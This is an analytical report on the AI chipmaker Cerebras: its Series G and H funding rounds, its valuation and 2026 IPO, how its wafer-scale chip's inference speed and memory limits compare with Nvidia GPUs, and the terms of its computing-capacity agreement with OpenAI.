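| Total raised | $85 million | $1.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Alpha Wave | $45 million | $45 million | $100 million |
| Benchmark | – | $25 million | $225 million |
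| Fidelity | – | $700 million | $100 million |

The price rose about sixfold in 20 months, in two steps of nearly equal proportion. Most of the first step was a recovery from a low point, since the September 2025 price was only 31% above the $27.74 that G42 had paid in 2021. The second step took four months, compared with sixteen for the first, and raised the price far above anything investors had paid before. The IPO price of $185 was another 2.1 times the Series H price.

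Investors who bought when the price was lowest had large gains by the Series H. Alpha Wave paid its first $45 million in September 2024, the month Cerebras published its first S-1, for shares worth about $273 million at the Series H price.

Fidelity and Atreides Management led Series G, and Fidelity supplied nearly two-thirds of the money. The hedge fund and venture investor Tiger Global led Series H. Cerebras did not have to disclose Tiger's share, because Tiger did not own more than 5% of the company. The other investors included AMD, the chip company that had bought the founders' previous business.

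Benchmark made the largest Series H purchase that Cerebras disclosed. The venture capital firm was one of the company's first backers, and its partner Eric Vishria sits on the Cerebras board. Temkin's *The DOJ tightens the screws on Netflix* reports that Benchmark raised special funds for the investment. The firm put nine times as much money into Series H as into Series G, although the shares cost two and a half times as much. Few outsiders are likely to have known the company as well, so the purchase is some evidence that the price was defensible. A large purchase by a new investor would be stronger evidence, because Benchmark already owned a big stake that the higher price made more valuable on paper.

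Accounts differ on whether Series H took place in January or February. Cerebras signed the purchase agreement in January and received the money in several instalments through February. Cerebras (2026) announced the closing in a statement dated 3 February. January is the better date for comparing prices, because the investors agreed to $89.02 then. Series G is likewise usually dated to September 2025, when its investors signed, although they were still paying in October.

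### From a share price to a $23 billion valuation

Investors value a private company by multiplying the price of its newest shares by the total number of shares. The *pre-money* valuation excludes the shares they are buying, while the *post-money* valuation includes them and so counts the new cash as part of the company's value. This explains the two figures reported for Series H. On 13 January, Bloomberg's *Cerebras in Discussions to Raise Funds at $22 Billion Valuation* (2026) gave the pre-money figure of $22 billion. Three weeks later, Cerebras announced a post-money valuation of about $23 billion, which includes the $1 billion it raised.

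The equivalent figure for Series G was $8.1 billion. On that basis the company's value rose 2.8-fold between the two rounds, or "nearly threefold", as Temkin put it. The share price, which determines how much existing shareholders gained, rose only 2.5-fold because the number of shares in the calculation also grew. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 224 million shares for Series G and 258 million for Series H.

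The 258 million is also far more than the roughly 184 million shares Cerebras had just before the IPO. At the end of 2025, its employees held options and stock awards covering another 43.6 million. OpenAI held a warrant to buy up to 33.4 million shares for almost nothing. Together these come to about 261 million shares, or $23.2 billion at the Series H price. Cerebras did not publish its own count, but the close match suggests that the $23 billion includes the whole warrant. OpenAI gets all of those shares only if it buys much more computing capacity than it has committed to. Without the warrant, the valuation at the same price would be about $20.3 billion.

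This kind of valuation also assumes that every share is worth as much as the new ones. The new shares were preferred shares, whose owners are usually paid before ordinary shareholders if a company fails or is sold cheaply, so an ordinary share should be worth a little less. Cerebras ignored the difference in December 2025, when it bought 2.2 million ordinary shares from employees at the full Series G price. The sellers, who included the chief financial officer and the chief operating officer, received $78.1 million. The same shares would have been worth $192 million at the price new investors agreed to the next month.

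### What changed between September and January

By far the biggest change was the OpenAI agreement, which Cerebras signed in December and announced in January. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras raises $1B more for its wafer-size AI chip* (2026) put its reported value at more than $10 billion. Cerebras later put it at more than $20 billion, about 40 times the company's 2025 revenue. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion in January to help build the capacity.

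Series G investors had bought into a company whose revenue still came mostly from Abu Dhabi. Four months later, investors could expect years of orders from OpenAI, provided that Cerebras could deliver and OpenAI could pay. Current sales alone would not have justified the new $23 billion valuation, which was about 45 times 2025 revenue, compared with 16 times for the Series G valuation. One person told ION Analytics that, by some estimates, revenue could approach $1 billion in 2026, which would lower the multiple to about 23.

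Nvidia may have helped too. On 24 December it agreed to license the technology of Groq, another start-up that makes inference chips, and to hire some of its executives, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). An analyst in Fortune's *Nvidia's Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip building are* (2025) thought the deal could raise the value of every company in the field, and expected d-Matrix, a smaller rival, to get a much higher valuation in its next round.

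The deal supported Cerebras's argument that inference needs different chips, because Nvidia was willing to pay for a design other than its own GPUs. But it could also have worried Cerebras's investors, because Nvidia planned to build Groq's design into its own products, which would make Nvidia a more direct competitor. We can't separate the deal's effect on the Series H price from that of the OpenAI agreement, but the OpenAI agreement was worth far more to Cerebras and would probably have raised the price on its own.

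The IPO filing gave investors another reason to pay more. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so buyers usually want a discount, but anyone who bought in January 2026 could expect a stock market listing within months.

### Why Cerebras filed confidentially

Most US companies once had to make their first filing in public, according to Mondaq's *SEC staff expands draft registration statement accommodations*. The 2012 JOBS Act let emerging growth companies submit drafts privately, and in 2017 the SEC extended this to all companies planning an IPO, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025).

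Filing confidentially was especially useful to Cerebras that winter because its business was changing so fast. The OpenAI warrant expires on 24 December 2035, so if it runs for exactly ten years, Cerebras issued it and signed the accompanying agreement two days after submitting the draft S-1. The $1 billion loan and Series H followed in January, and a partnership with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in March. Cerebras also had to replace its accounts with audited figures for 2025. It could cover all of this in the one version it published.

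The SEC's questions stay private even longer. The agency publishes its letters to a company, and the company's replies, no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission expands nonpublic review process for draft registration statements*. For Cerebras, that meant June, several weeks after the shares began trading.

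Although the filing was confidential, The Information reported it, citing a person involved in the decision. That report came out on 23 February, according to Newsquawk's *US AI company Cerebras reportedly confidentially files for a US IPO* (2026), eleven days before the better-known Bloomberg report.

The Information also reported that Cerebras had notified Delaware, where it is incorporated, that it was creating preferred shares priced far below those in its last funding round. The Information suggested that these shares might attract private investors before the IPO. Cerebras listed no sales of such shares to its directors or large shareholders in its final prospectus, so if it sold any, it probably sold them to other investors.

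### The reports of 6 March

Bloomberg published its report on the afternoon of Friday 6 March, New York time. The Star ran a longer version three days later as *AI chipmaker Cerebras taps Morgan Stanley for IPO return* (2026). All its news came from people who declined to be named because the information was private, and Bloomberg warned that details could change.

Bloomberg's claims were not equally well sourced. It attributed the choice of Morgan Stanley to its sources in general. "Some of the people" gave the figure of about $2 billion and said the listing could come as soon as April. Only one person said that Cerebras had filed new paperwork and would meet analysts and prospective investors that month. The new filing was still the best-supported claim, because The Information had already reported it, citing a person involved.

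Morgan Stanley replaced Citigroup and Barclays as lead bank, though both still worked on the IPO. They had led the 2024 attempt and, according to Cerebras, found the buyers for Series G in September 2025. Morgan Stanley also provided Cerebras with a $125 million credit line that could grow to $850 million after the IPO, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026). Banks often lend to companies whose share sales they hope to manage, so the credit line may have helped Morgan Stanley win the job, or it may have come with it.

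The investor meetings had probably begun before March. Around mid-February, ION Analytics cited two people who said early meetings were already under way. In the same article, three people said the company considered an April listing feasible, though one of them said it could slip to June.

### A weak market for new shares

Cerebras was preparing to sell shares at a bad time. In early February, Goldman Sachs analysts expected the number of US IPOs to double to 120 in 2026. But by 20 February, the broker Clear Street had withdrawn its offering and other companies had cut or postponed theirs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Companies rethink IPOs in 2026 as market volatility tests valuations* (2026). The number of companies filing for an IPO then fell in March, when it usually rises. That had not happened since at least 2015, except at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ION Analytics'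 *March filing slowdown opens elusive stage for 2Q IPO candidates* (2026).

Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) counted 34 IPOs in the first quarter, down from 53 a year earlier. It attributed the slowdown to a fall in technology shares, new tariff disputes, trouble in private lending and war in the Middle East. The total raised still rose from $8.5 billion to $9.9 billion because the average offering was larger. Only one company, the electrical equipment maker Forgent, raised more than $1 billion. A $2 billion IPO would have equalled about a fifth of the quarter's total.

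The slump hit Cerebras less directly than software companies. Investors were selling software shares partly because they feared AI would make the products obsolete, and Cerebras supplies computing power for AI. Its IPO still depended on demand for AI shares, and ION Analytics named it among the companies watching the market before committing.

Waiting too long was also risky. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had reportedly just filed for an enormous IPO that could come in June, and some bankers feared it would take up investors' money and attention. An IPO needs about a month between the S-1's publication and the sale of shares, so a company that wanted to go public before June had to publish its S-1 in April or very early May.

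### The public filing of 17 April

Cerebras published its S-1 on Friday 17 April and said in its announcement that it had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price. The $2 billion figure in that day's coverage therefore did not come from the company. Bloomberg repeated it from its own March report, and Renaissance Capital presented it as an estimate.

The filing confirmed most of what the unnamed sources had said. Cerebras had submitted new paperwork, which listed Morgan Stanley first among the banks, followed by Citigroup and Barclays. The S-1 gave no direct evidence of the investor meetings, but they almost certainly took place. By 1 May, before the road show had started, the banks had indications of interest worth more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Target Up to $4 Billion* (2026).

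Cerebras listed two weeks after the end of April, the earliest month Bloomberg's sources had given ("as soon as April"). Cerebras (2026) announced the start of the road show on 4 May, and the shares began trading ten days later. To list by the end of April under the SEC's 15-day rule, even with a one-week road show, Cerebras would have had to publish its S-1 by about 8 April.

The $2 billion figure was much further off. Raising that much at the Series H price would have meant selling about 22.5 million shares. On 4 May, Cerebras offered 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each, for a total of $3.2 billion to $3.5 billion. If the banks also used their option on another 4.2 million shares, the total at the top of the range would be just over $4 billion, which explains the "as much as $4 billion" that Bloomberg had reported three days earlier. The March figure may well have been accurate at the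 time. Two months later, Cerebras could offer more shares, and the bottom of its price range was 29% above what the Series H investors had paid.

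## How the wafer-size chip competes with Nvidia

Investors bought Cerebras shares at these prices largely because its chip generates a language model's answers faster than Nvidia's GPUs do. The chip is faster mainly because its memory sits on the chip itself, but it has much less memory than a GPU, which makes it harder to serve many users cheaply.

### Why memory limits speed

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that often appears in speed tests, has about 70 billion of them. To write a token, the chip takes the numbers that represent the previous token, multiplies them by the weights in the model's first layer, passes the result to the second layer, and so on. The last layer scores every possible next token. The chip picks one, adds it to the answer and starts again from the first layer.

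The units that do the arithmetic can hold only a tiny part of the weights at a time. They have to fetch the rest from memory, and for the next token they have to fetch everything again. The chip can't save time by working on the tenth token while it writes the ninth, because the tenth depends on the ninth. (Some systems let a small model guess a few tokens ahead and have the large model check them in one pass, which helps when the guesses are right.)

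Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study by Nvidia researchers, reduced this to a short formula:

- Time per token = computing time or reading time, whichever is longer, plus delays
- Reading time = (weights + stored context) ÷ memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. The stored context, or KV cache, holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the chip does not have to reprocess that text for every token. The delays arise mostly when parts of the system wait for each other. With one user, computing takes so little time that the arithmetic units in Davies and colleagues' model work at 1% of their capacity or less. The time needed to read from memory then determines the speed, unless the delays are long.

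GPUs keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Nvidia's B200, the GPU that Cerebras uses for comparison, has 192 gigabytes of HBM and reads about 8 terabytes a second from it, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026). Memory on the processor itself, called SRAM, is much faster but takes up far more silicon per bit, so an ordinary processor has room for only a few hundred megabytes.

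### Inside the WSE-3

The WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres and has 900,000 cores, 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) a second of memory bandwidth. Half the silicon is memory, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The bandwidth figure is the total for many small blocks of memory, which the cores read at the same time.

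Chip factories can print only about 858 square millimetres at a time, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Cerebras's chip by printing the same pattern 84 times in a 12 by 7 grid. Each copy is a *die*, which on a normal wafer would be cut out as a separate chip. Factories usually leave the strips between dies empty for the saw, but Cerebras runs wires across them so that data can move between dies as if they were a single chip.

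Every wafer also has defects. A maker of small chips can throw away the faulty ones, but Cerebras would have to throw away the whole wafer. It therefore makes each core very small and builds about 970,000 of them, 70,000 more than it needs. When a core is faulty, the chip switches it off and routes data around it. Xie and colleagues report that nearly every wafer ends up usable. But Cerebras has to order a custom set of printing masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch, to suit that batch's defects.

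Each wafer needs about 25 kilowatts of power and its own liquid cooling. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one CS-3 machine and its memory server cost about $450,000. The bare wafer accounts for only about $20,000 of that.

Cerebras's advertised computing power is harder to interpret than its memory figures. The company advertises 125 petaflops (125 thousand trillion operations a second), but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is a "sparse" figure, which assumes the chip can skip many multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Cerebras has published no figure without that assumption. Xie and colleagues say the 125-petaflop figure assumes the chip can skip seven operations in eight, so they put its computing power without skipping at 15.6 petaflops.

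### From 2,625 times the bandwidth to 15 times the speed

Llama 3.3 70B illustrates the effect of the difference in bandwidth. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, its 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one B200. Three wafers hold only 132 gigabytes, so Cerebras needs at least four, the number it has used for Llama 70B. Each wafer holds about a quarter of the layers and passes its result to the next. Because a user's token goes through the wafers one after another, adding wafers does not add bandwidth for that user.

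| | Nvidia B200 | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 192 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s |
| Time to read 140 GB | 17.5 milliseconds | 6.7 microseconds |
| Highest possible speed for one user | 57 tokens/s | 150,000 tokens/s |

The two ceilings differ by a factor of 2,625, a figure Cerebras gives in a chart in its prospectus. In the same chart, it says the result is inference "up to 15 times" faster. The 15 comes from its tests of 14 April 2026, in which Cerebras generated 2,457 tokens a second with Llama 3.3 70B and the fastest of four large cloud companies generated 164.

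The GPU figure of 164 tokens a second explains part of the missing speed, because it is almost three times the ceiling for a single B200. Cloud companies can exceed that ceiling by splitting every layer across several GPUs, which read their shares of the weights at the same time and so combine their bandwidth for one user. They can also store the weights in 8 bits, which halves the amount of data the GPUs have to read. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) modelled both methods for Llama 3 70B on Nvidia's older H100 and found a maximum of 152 tokens a second, with 24 GPUs.

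Cerebras's loss is larger. At 2,457 tokens a second, each token takes about 407 microseconds, but reading the weights should take only 7 microseconds. Arithmetic adds about 9 microseconds, at two operations per weight and 15.6 petaflops. Moving the result between wafers adds roughly 20, since each of the four transfers has a delay of about 5 microseconds. That leaves more than 90% of the time unexplained.

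Most of it probably goes on communication within the wafer. The cores split each multiplication and must combine their partial results before the next step can start. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, each taking as little as 0.8 microseconds on a hypothetical wafer-scale chip. Llama 70B has 80 layers, so the exchanges would take 192 microseconds, almost half the total. This is a rough estimate, because their chip is smaller than the WSE-3 and nobody has built it. But tests on real Cerebras hardware also suggest that communication is the problem. *WaferLLM* (2025) found that using more cores can slow token generation, because messages take longer to cross the chip.

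So Cerebras gets about 1/61 of the speed its bandwidth would allow, while GPU clouds get 2.9 times the speed of a single B200. Together, these two factors account for the whole difference between 2,625 and 15. Davies and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. Doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth of current GPU memory made answers much faster, but further increases helped less and less because the delays remained.

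### Measured speeds

The lead depends on the model. On the same day in April, Cerebras reported 1,735 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, about four to seven times the 241 to 458 that four large clouds reached. Gpt-oss-120b has more weights than Llama 70B but uses only a small part of them for each token, so GPUs have less to read. This may explain why Cerebras's lead is smaller.

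Cerebras measured its own speeds in those tests and took the clouds' speeds from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm. The firm's *Cerebras* page, with data from September 2026, gives speeds for the Cerebras service close to the company's own figures, at 1,694 to 1,779 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, depending on how long the model reasons. *Token Arena*, a paper from May 2026, gives a much higher 2,988. It's not clear why, since Cerebras's April test also used prompts of 10,000 tokens.

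All these tests measure online services, whose providers choose the hardware and software. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Harvard and Meta, ran a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a CS-3 they had access to. The CS-3 took 22.89% as long per token as an H100, making it about 4.4 times as fast, a modest lead over a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Cerebras's commercial service may well do better, because the researchers used the company's open software, which is mainly for training.

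| Model | Date | Hardware or service | Tokens/s for one user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | April 2026 | Cerebras cloud | 2,457 | Cerebras |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April 2026 | Four large clouds | 62–164 | Cerebras |
| gpt-oss-120b | April 2026 | Cerebras cloud | 1,735 | Cerebras |
| gpt-oss-120b | April 2026 | Four large clouds | 241–458 | Cerebras |
| gpt-oss-120b | May 2026 | Cerebras cloud | 2,988 | *Token Arena* |
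| gpt-oss-120b | September 2026 | Cerebras cloud | 1,694–1,779 | Artificial Analysis |
| Llama 3.1 8B | April 2026 | One CS-3 | 4.4 times an H100 | Golden and colleagues |

### What speed costs

A company that runs AI models also cares about how many tokens its hardware produces for all users together, because that determines what each token costs. GPUs do well on this measure because of *batching*. Once a GPU has fetched a weight from memory, the GPU can use that weight for many users before fetching the next one. With a hundred users, reading the weights once produces a hundred tokens. Each user waits a little longer, but the GPU's arithmetic units spend less time idle.

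In Davies and colleagues' model of a large GPU system running Llama 70B, slowing each user from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second raised total output per watt almost thirtyfold. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* reports real tests in which one B200 processed 44,489 tokens a second in total while each user received 50 tokens a second, at 1.1 cents per million tokens. The test used eight prompt tokens for every answer token, so even if the total includes the prompts, the GPU was serving about a hundred users at once.

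Cerebras can batch too, but it soon runs out of memory because each user needs a separate KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 405B, a larger model, Davies and colleagues calculate 15.75 gigabytes per user at a context of 64,000 tokens. The WSE-3 has room for only two such caches, even before it stores any weights. Requests from AI coding tools are often longer than that. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 of them and found a median length of roughly 96,000 tokens. Almost half were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026.

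Buying more wafers is an expensive way to get memory. Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 CS-3s cost as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300 with 20 terabytes of HBM each. The racks hold 100 terabytes in total, compared with about one on the wafers. Each wafer's connection to the outside also carries only 150 gigabytes a second, a sixth of what a single Blackwell GPU has. Cerebras can't easily add more connections, because all 84 dies on a wafer need the same pattern. Any connector on the edge dies would also take up space on the middle ones, where it would be useless.

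Golden and colleagues found these limits when they modelled Llama 70B with very long prompts. Cerebras had the best combination of speed and energy use for small batches, but chips from Nvidia, AMD and others overtook it as the batches grew. Davies and colleagues found that at low speeds per user, a wafer-scale design could be almost ten times less cost-effective than GPUs. They work for Nvidia and modelled a hypothetical wafer, but their result is more credible because it agrees with that of Golden's team.

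A CS-3 uses 80% of its maximum power when idle, compared with 20% for an H100. According to Golden and colleagues, a CS-3 would match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s if it were busy 34% of the time. Cerebras therefore has to keep its machines busy to benefit from their efficiency.

Market prices reflect the same trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, with data from October 2026, gives the time and price for an average task in its test set. Cerebras took 0.9 minutes and charged $0.76, Microsoft's Azure took 3.8 minutes and charged $0.35, and CoreWeave took 10.5 minutes and charged about $0.07. However, 12.8% of requests to CoreWeave failed, compared with 0.7% at Cerebras. These prices do not show what it cost Cerebras to produce the tokens.

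Some customers will pay a lot for speed, and for them Cerebras doesn't have to match a GPU's cost per token. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that was supposed to be 2.5 times as fast, and in April 2026 SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on that version. SemiAnalysis's engineers refused to switch to a better model that lacked the fast mode. One firm's habits are weak evidence about the whole market, but they show that a slower, cheaper token is not always a substitute for a fast one.

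### Nvidia's other advantages

Nvidia also has the advantage in software. Programmers have used its CUDA platform since 2007, and most AI software runs on it. Cerebras has a compiler that converts models written in PyTorch, a popular programming framework, so customers do not need to write CUDA code. However, Golden and colleagues still had to use a special version of PyTorch and write extra code to run individual operations, and they had no simple way to change the batch size.

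Cloud customers avoid these problems because they only send and receive text. Cerebras's engineers still have to adapt each model, and its public service offers few. In May, according to Xie and colleagues, the largest model in full production there was gpt-oss-120b, and Cerebras had never offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, two of the most popular open models of 2025. The hardware can run large models, though. By August, Cerebras was running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models.

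Nvidia's size also helps it get supplies. According to Burke (2026), in the Futurum research note *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, all WSE-3 wafers come from TSMC's 5-nanometre production lines, and TSMC is converting some of these to a newer process to meet demand from Nvidia. Cerebras at least needs no HBM for its wafers, but it puts 6 terabytes of ordinary memory in the server that accompanies each machine. Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the parts cost from $350,000 to $450,000 because memory prices rose.

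Newer GPUs will narrow some of the gaps. Cerebras compared the WSE-3 with the B200, but Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has almost three times the B200's memory bandwidth. One Rubin GPU can also do 35 petaflops at 4-bit precision, more than twice the WSE-3's figure at 16-bit precision. The difference in precision favors Nvidia, but Xie and colleagues consider the comparison fair in practice because most commercial inference is moving to 4 bits.

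Cerebras gains less from new manufacturing processes because SRAM, the memory on its chips, has almost stopped shrinking, while logic circuits are still getting smaller. The first Cerebras chip had 18 gigabytes of SRAM, the second 40 and the third only 44. The most common 3-nanometre process would not make the memory cells any smaller, so Cerebras could fit more of them on a wafer only by including fewer cores.

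The Groq deal of December 2025 gave Nvidia a more direct competitor to Cerebras's wafer. Groq's chips also keep the weights in SRAM, but they are small, holding about 500 megabytes each, and connect to one another much better than wafers do. Nvidia plans to put them in the same racks as Rubin GPUs, with the GPUs processing prompts and the Groq chips generating answers. Burke calculates that a model with two trillion weights would need about 2,000 Groq chips but only 23 wafers, which would leave Cerebras with fewer connections to slow it down. But Nvidia could sell its version, which Burke expected to ship in 2026, to existing customers as part of a system they already know.

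Nvidia is also trying to make ordinary GPUs faster. In August 2026 it released TileRT, software that reduces total output to give each user more speed. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, think such software can bring GPUs close to the limit set by their memory bandwidth but not to the speeds of SRAM. The software appeals to customers because they can use it on hardware they already own.

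### Splitting the work with AWS

Cerebras's design with AWS divides the work much as Nvidia's does. The model first reads the prompt, a stage called *prefill*. The whole prompt is already available, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each weight it fetches for all of them, which makes computing power the bottleneck. The model then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called *decode*, in which bandwidth matters most.

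Processing prompts on the WSE-3 is expensive. Xie and colleagues treat one wafer as costing about as much as 16 Nvidia GPUs, which together have far more computing power than the wafer. In the AWS design, Amazon's Trainium3 chips process the prompt and build the KV cache, then send the cache over a fast network to a CS-3, which generates the answer.

Cerebras expected the design, which the two companies had yet to build, to produce five times as many tokens from the same amount of hardware. That gain is plausible for work such as coding, where prompts are long and wafers would otherwise spend much of their time processing them. Moving the cache takes several milliseconds, which delays the first token but not the ones after it. The design does less to relieve the shortage of memory, because the cache still has to fit on the wafer while the model generates output.

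Another drawback of the split is that a customer must choose how many chips of each kind to buy and then keep that ratio for years. Xie and colleagues note that demand has already shifted. Reasoning models made answers longer, and later coding agents began to reuse stored prompts, which reduced the work of reading them. An owner of GPUs can move some of them from one job to the other.

In July 2026, AMD (2026) announced a similar system that combines its Helios GPU racks with Cerebras's wafers. Cerebras planned to install the racks in its own data centres and offer the combined system through its cloud in the second half of the year.

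### The CS-4

On 18 August 2026, Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers. It advertised six times the bandwidth of a CS-3, but that compares three wafers with one. Per wafer, the changes are smaller:

| Per wafer | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Connection to other machines | 1.2 terabits/s | 2.4 terabits/s |
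| Shortest delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 2 microseconds |

Cerebras calls the processor the WSE-3 Turbo. According to Xie and colleagues, it is the same 5-nanometre design as before, but better power delivery and cooling let it run at twice the clock speed. Doubling the clock speed should help more than doubling the bandwidth alone, because it also speeds up communication across the wafer, which the Llama example suggests takes most of the time. Xie and colleagues expect a wafer to cost about as much as before, so a customer would get twice the speed for similar money.

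Cerebras reported that the CS-4 runs gpt-oss-120b at more than 4,400 tokens a second, which it described as up to 30 times the speed of GPUs. That implies a GPU speed of about 147 tokens a second. All four clouds in Cerebras's April test ran the same model faster than that, and the CS-4 would be 10 to 18 times as fast as they were. The prompts may have been different, but 30, like the earlier figure of 15, is best read as a maximum. In late September, Cerebras's public service still ran gpt-oss-120b at about 1,700 tokens a second. The first CS-4s were due to ship that quarter.

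The claims about energy differ more. Cerebras advertises up to ten times more output per watt than the CS-3. Xie and colleagues expect at best a slight improvement, because a rack uses 125 to 135 kilowatts, nearly twice as much power per wafer as before. The tenfold figure may include gains from serving more users at a time, but Cerebras (2026) attributes it to "internal benchmarking and projections", so outsiders can't check it yet. The company's promise of 1,000 tokens a second for models with ten trillion weights is also an extrapolation.

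Making wafers faster does not reduce the number needed to hold a model. Xie and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, would need about 20 wafers at its full context length, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The 40-wafer system would cost more than $20 million.

Cerebras plans to deal with the memory shortage later. At the Hot Chips conference in August, it said the CS-5 would arrive in 2027 and generate up to 10,000 tokens a second for one user, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Davies and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that hardware alone could not reach that speed with large models. The CS-6 is to have conventional memory stacked on top of the wafer, which would leave more room for cores. Xie and colleagues question how soon this can work, because Cerebras would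 have to bond two whole wafers and keep them from pulling apart as they heat up.

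## What OpenAI agreed to buy, and on what terms

In December 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to buy computing capacity from Cerebras. Under the agreement, OpenAI is also Cerebras's lender and can become one of its larger shareholders. The deal probably did more than anything else to lift Cerebras's valuation.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Cerebras considered a partnership as early as 2017, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already invested his own money in Cerebras.

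### 750 megawatts, with an option on 1,250 more

The contract measures computing capacity by the electric power it uses, as is common for large data centres. OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts. The CS-3 uses about 25 kilowatts per wafer, so that would be enough for 30,000 CS-3 machines, or somewhat fewer in practice because servers and cooling also need power. The newer CS-4 uses more power per wafer, so 750 megawatts would run about 17,000 of its wafers.

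Cerebras expects to deliver the capacity in instalments from 2026 to 2028. The news site Claw Times, drawing on the S-1 and CNBC, reports a pace of 250 megawatts a year. OpenAI commits to each instalment for three or four years and can extend the term to five, so it could still be using the last machines in 2033.

OpenAI has to buy all 750 megawatts of computing capacity in its contract with Cerebras. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) understates this commitment by describing the purchase as "up to" 750 megawatts. The contract is "take-or-pay", meaning that OpenAI pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, but only once Cerebras has delivered it.

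OpenAI can, but is not obliged to, buy a further 1.25 gigawatts, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. It can order this capacity in tranches for installation by the end of 2030.

Cerebras will host the machines, which OpenAI wants for faster responses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). One early product is Codex-Spark, an OpenAI coding tool that runs on Cerebras hardware.

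The companies also agreed to design future OpenAI models for future Cerebras hardware. This could be worth a lot to Cerebras. Developers usually design their models for GPUs, but OpenAI can choose a model size and structure that suit the wafer's small memory from the start. Cerebras also learns what a leading developer will need before settling the design of its next chip. But engineers who work on features for OpenAI have less time for other customers, who may need something different.

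### Why the price went from $10 billion to $20 billion

Neither company gave a price when they announced the deal on 14 January 2026. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg that it was worth more than $10 billion. In the S-1 it published in April, Cerebras valued the same deal at more than $20 billion, a figure that also appears in The Information's *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips*.

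OpenAI's order did not grow between the January announcement and the prospectus, which both give 750 megawatts, delivered through 2028. The price probably did not change either. On 31 December 2025, two weeks before the first reports, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet earned. It attributed "a significant amount" of this to OpenAI, and no other customer had a contract close to that size. Cerebras's list of important events in early 2026, in the same accounts, does not include a change to OpenAI's price.

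The deal was most likely worth more than $20 billion from the start, and the people who spoke to reporters gave a low minimum. They may have left out the cost of the data centres, for example. OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for expenses such as rent, building work, security and electricity. Cerebras includes these costs in its contracted revenue for the first 250 megawatts but leaves them out for the other 500, because it considers them too hard to predict. OpenAI's total bill should therefore be higher than the contracted figure. The reimbursements add to Cerebras's revenue but not to its profit, since they only cover costs.

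Another possibility is that the sources counted only the first few years. Claw Times wrote that OpenAI would spend the $20 billion over three years, but three years is the delivery period. Payments continue after that, and Cerebras expected to earn more than 40% of its contracted revenue after 2029.

The $20 billion figure also fits the cost of the machines better. SemiAnalysis estimates that each machine contains $450,000 in parts, so at 40 machines per megawatt, the hardware costs $18 million per megawatt. OpenAI would pay $13 million per megawatt in a $10 billion deal and $27 million in a $20 billion deal. The $18 million estimate is on the high side, because some of the power goes to other equipment and the CS-4 needs fewer wafers per megawatt. Even so, a $10 billion contract would have left Cerebras little or nothing after it paid for the hardware.

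### What Cerebras must deliver

Cerebras must deliver each tranche by a set date. It must also spread the capacity over a specified number of data centres, with a minimum amount at each site, and meet OpenAI's requirements for physical security and cybersecurity. OpenAI can cancel part or all of the agreement if Cerebras misses the delivery dates or if the service fails too often after delivery.

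Much of this is outside Cerebras's control because it rents its data centres. If a landlord finishes a building late, it may owe Cerebras a penalty, but the penalty may not cover Cerebras's losses, and Cerebras may still have to meet its own deadline. Cerebras said in the prospectus that it had already had disputes with data-centre providers, that buildings had been ready late, and that many developers had little experience with such projects.

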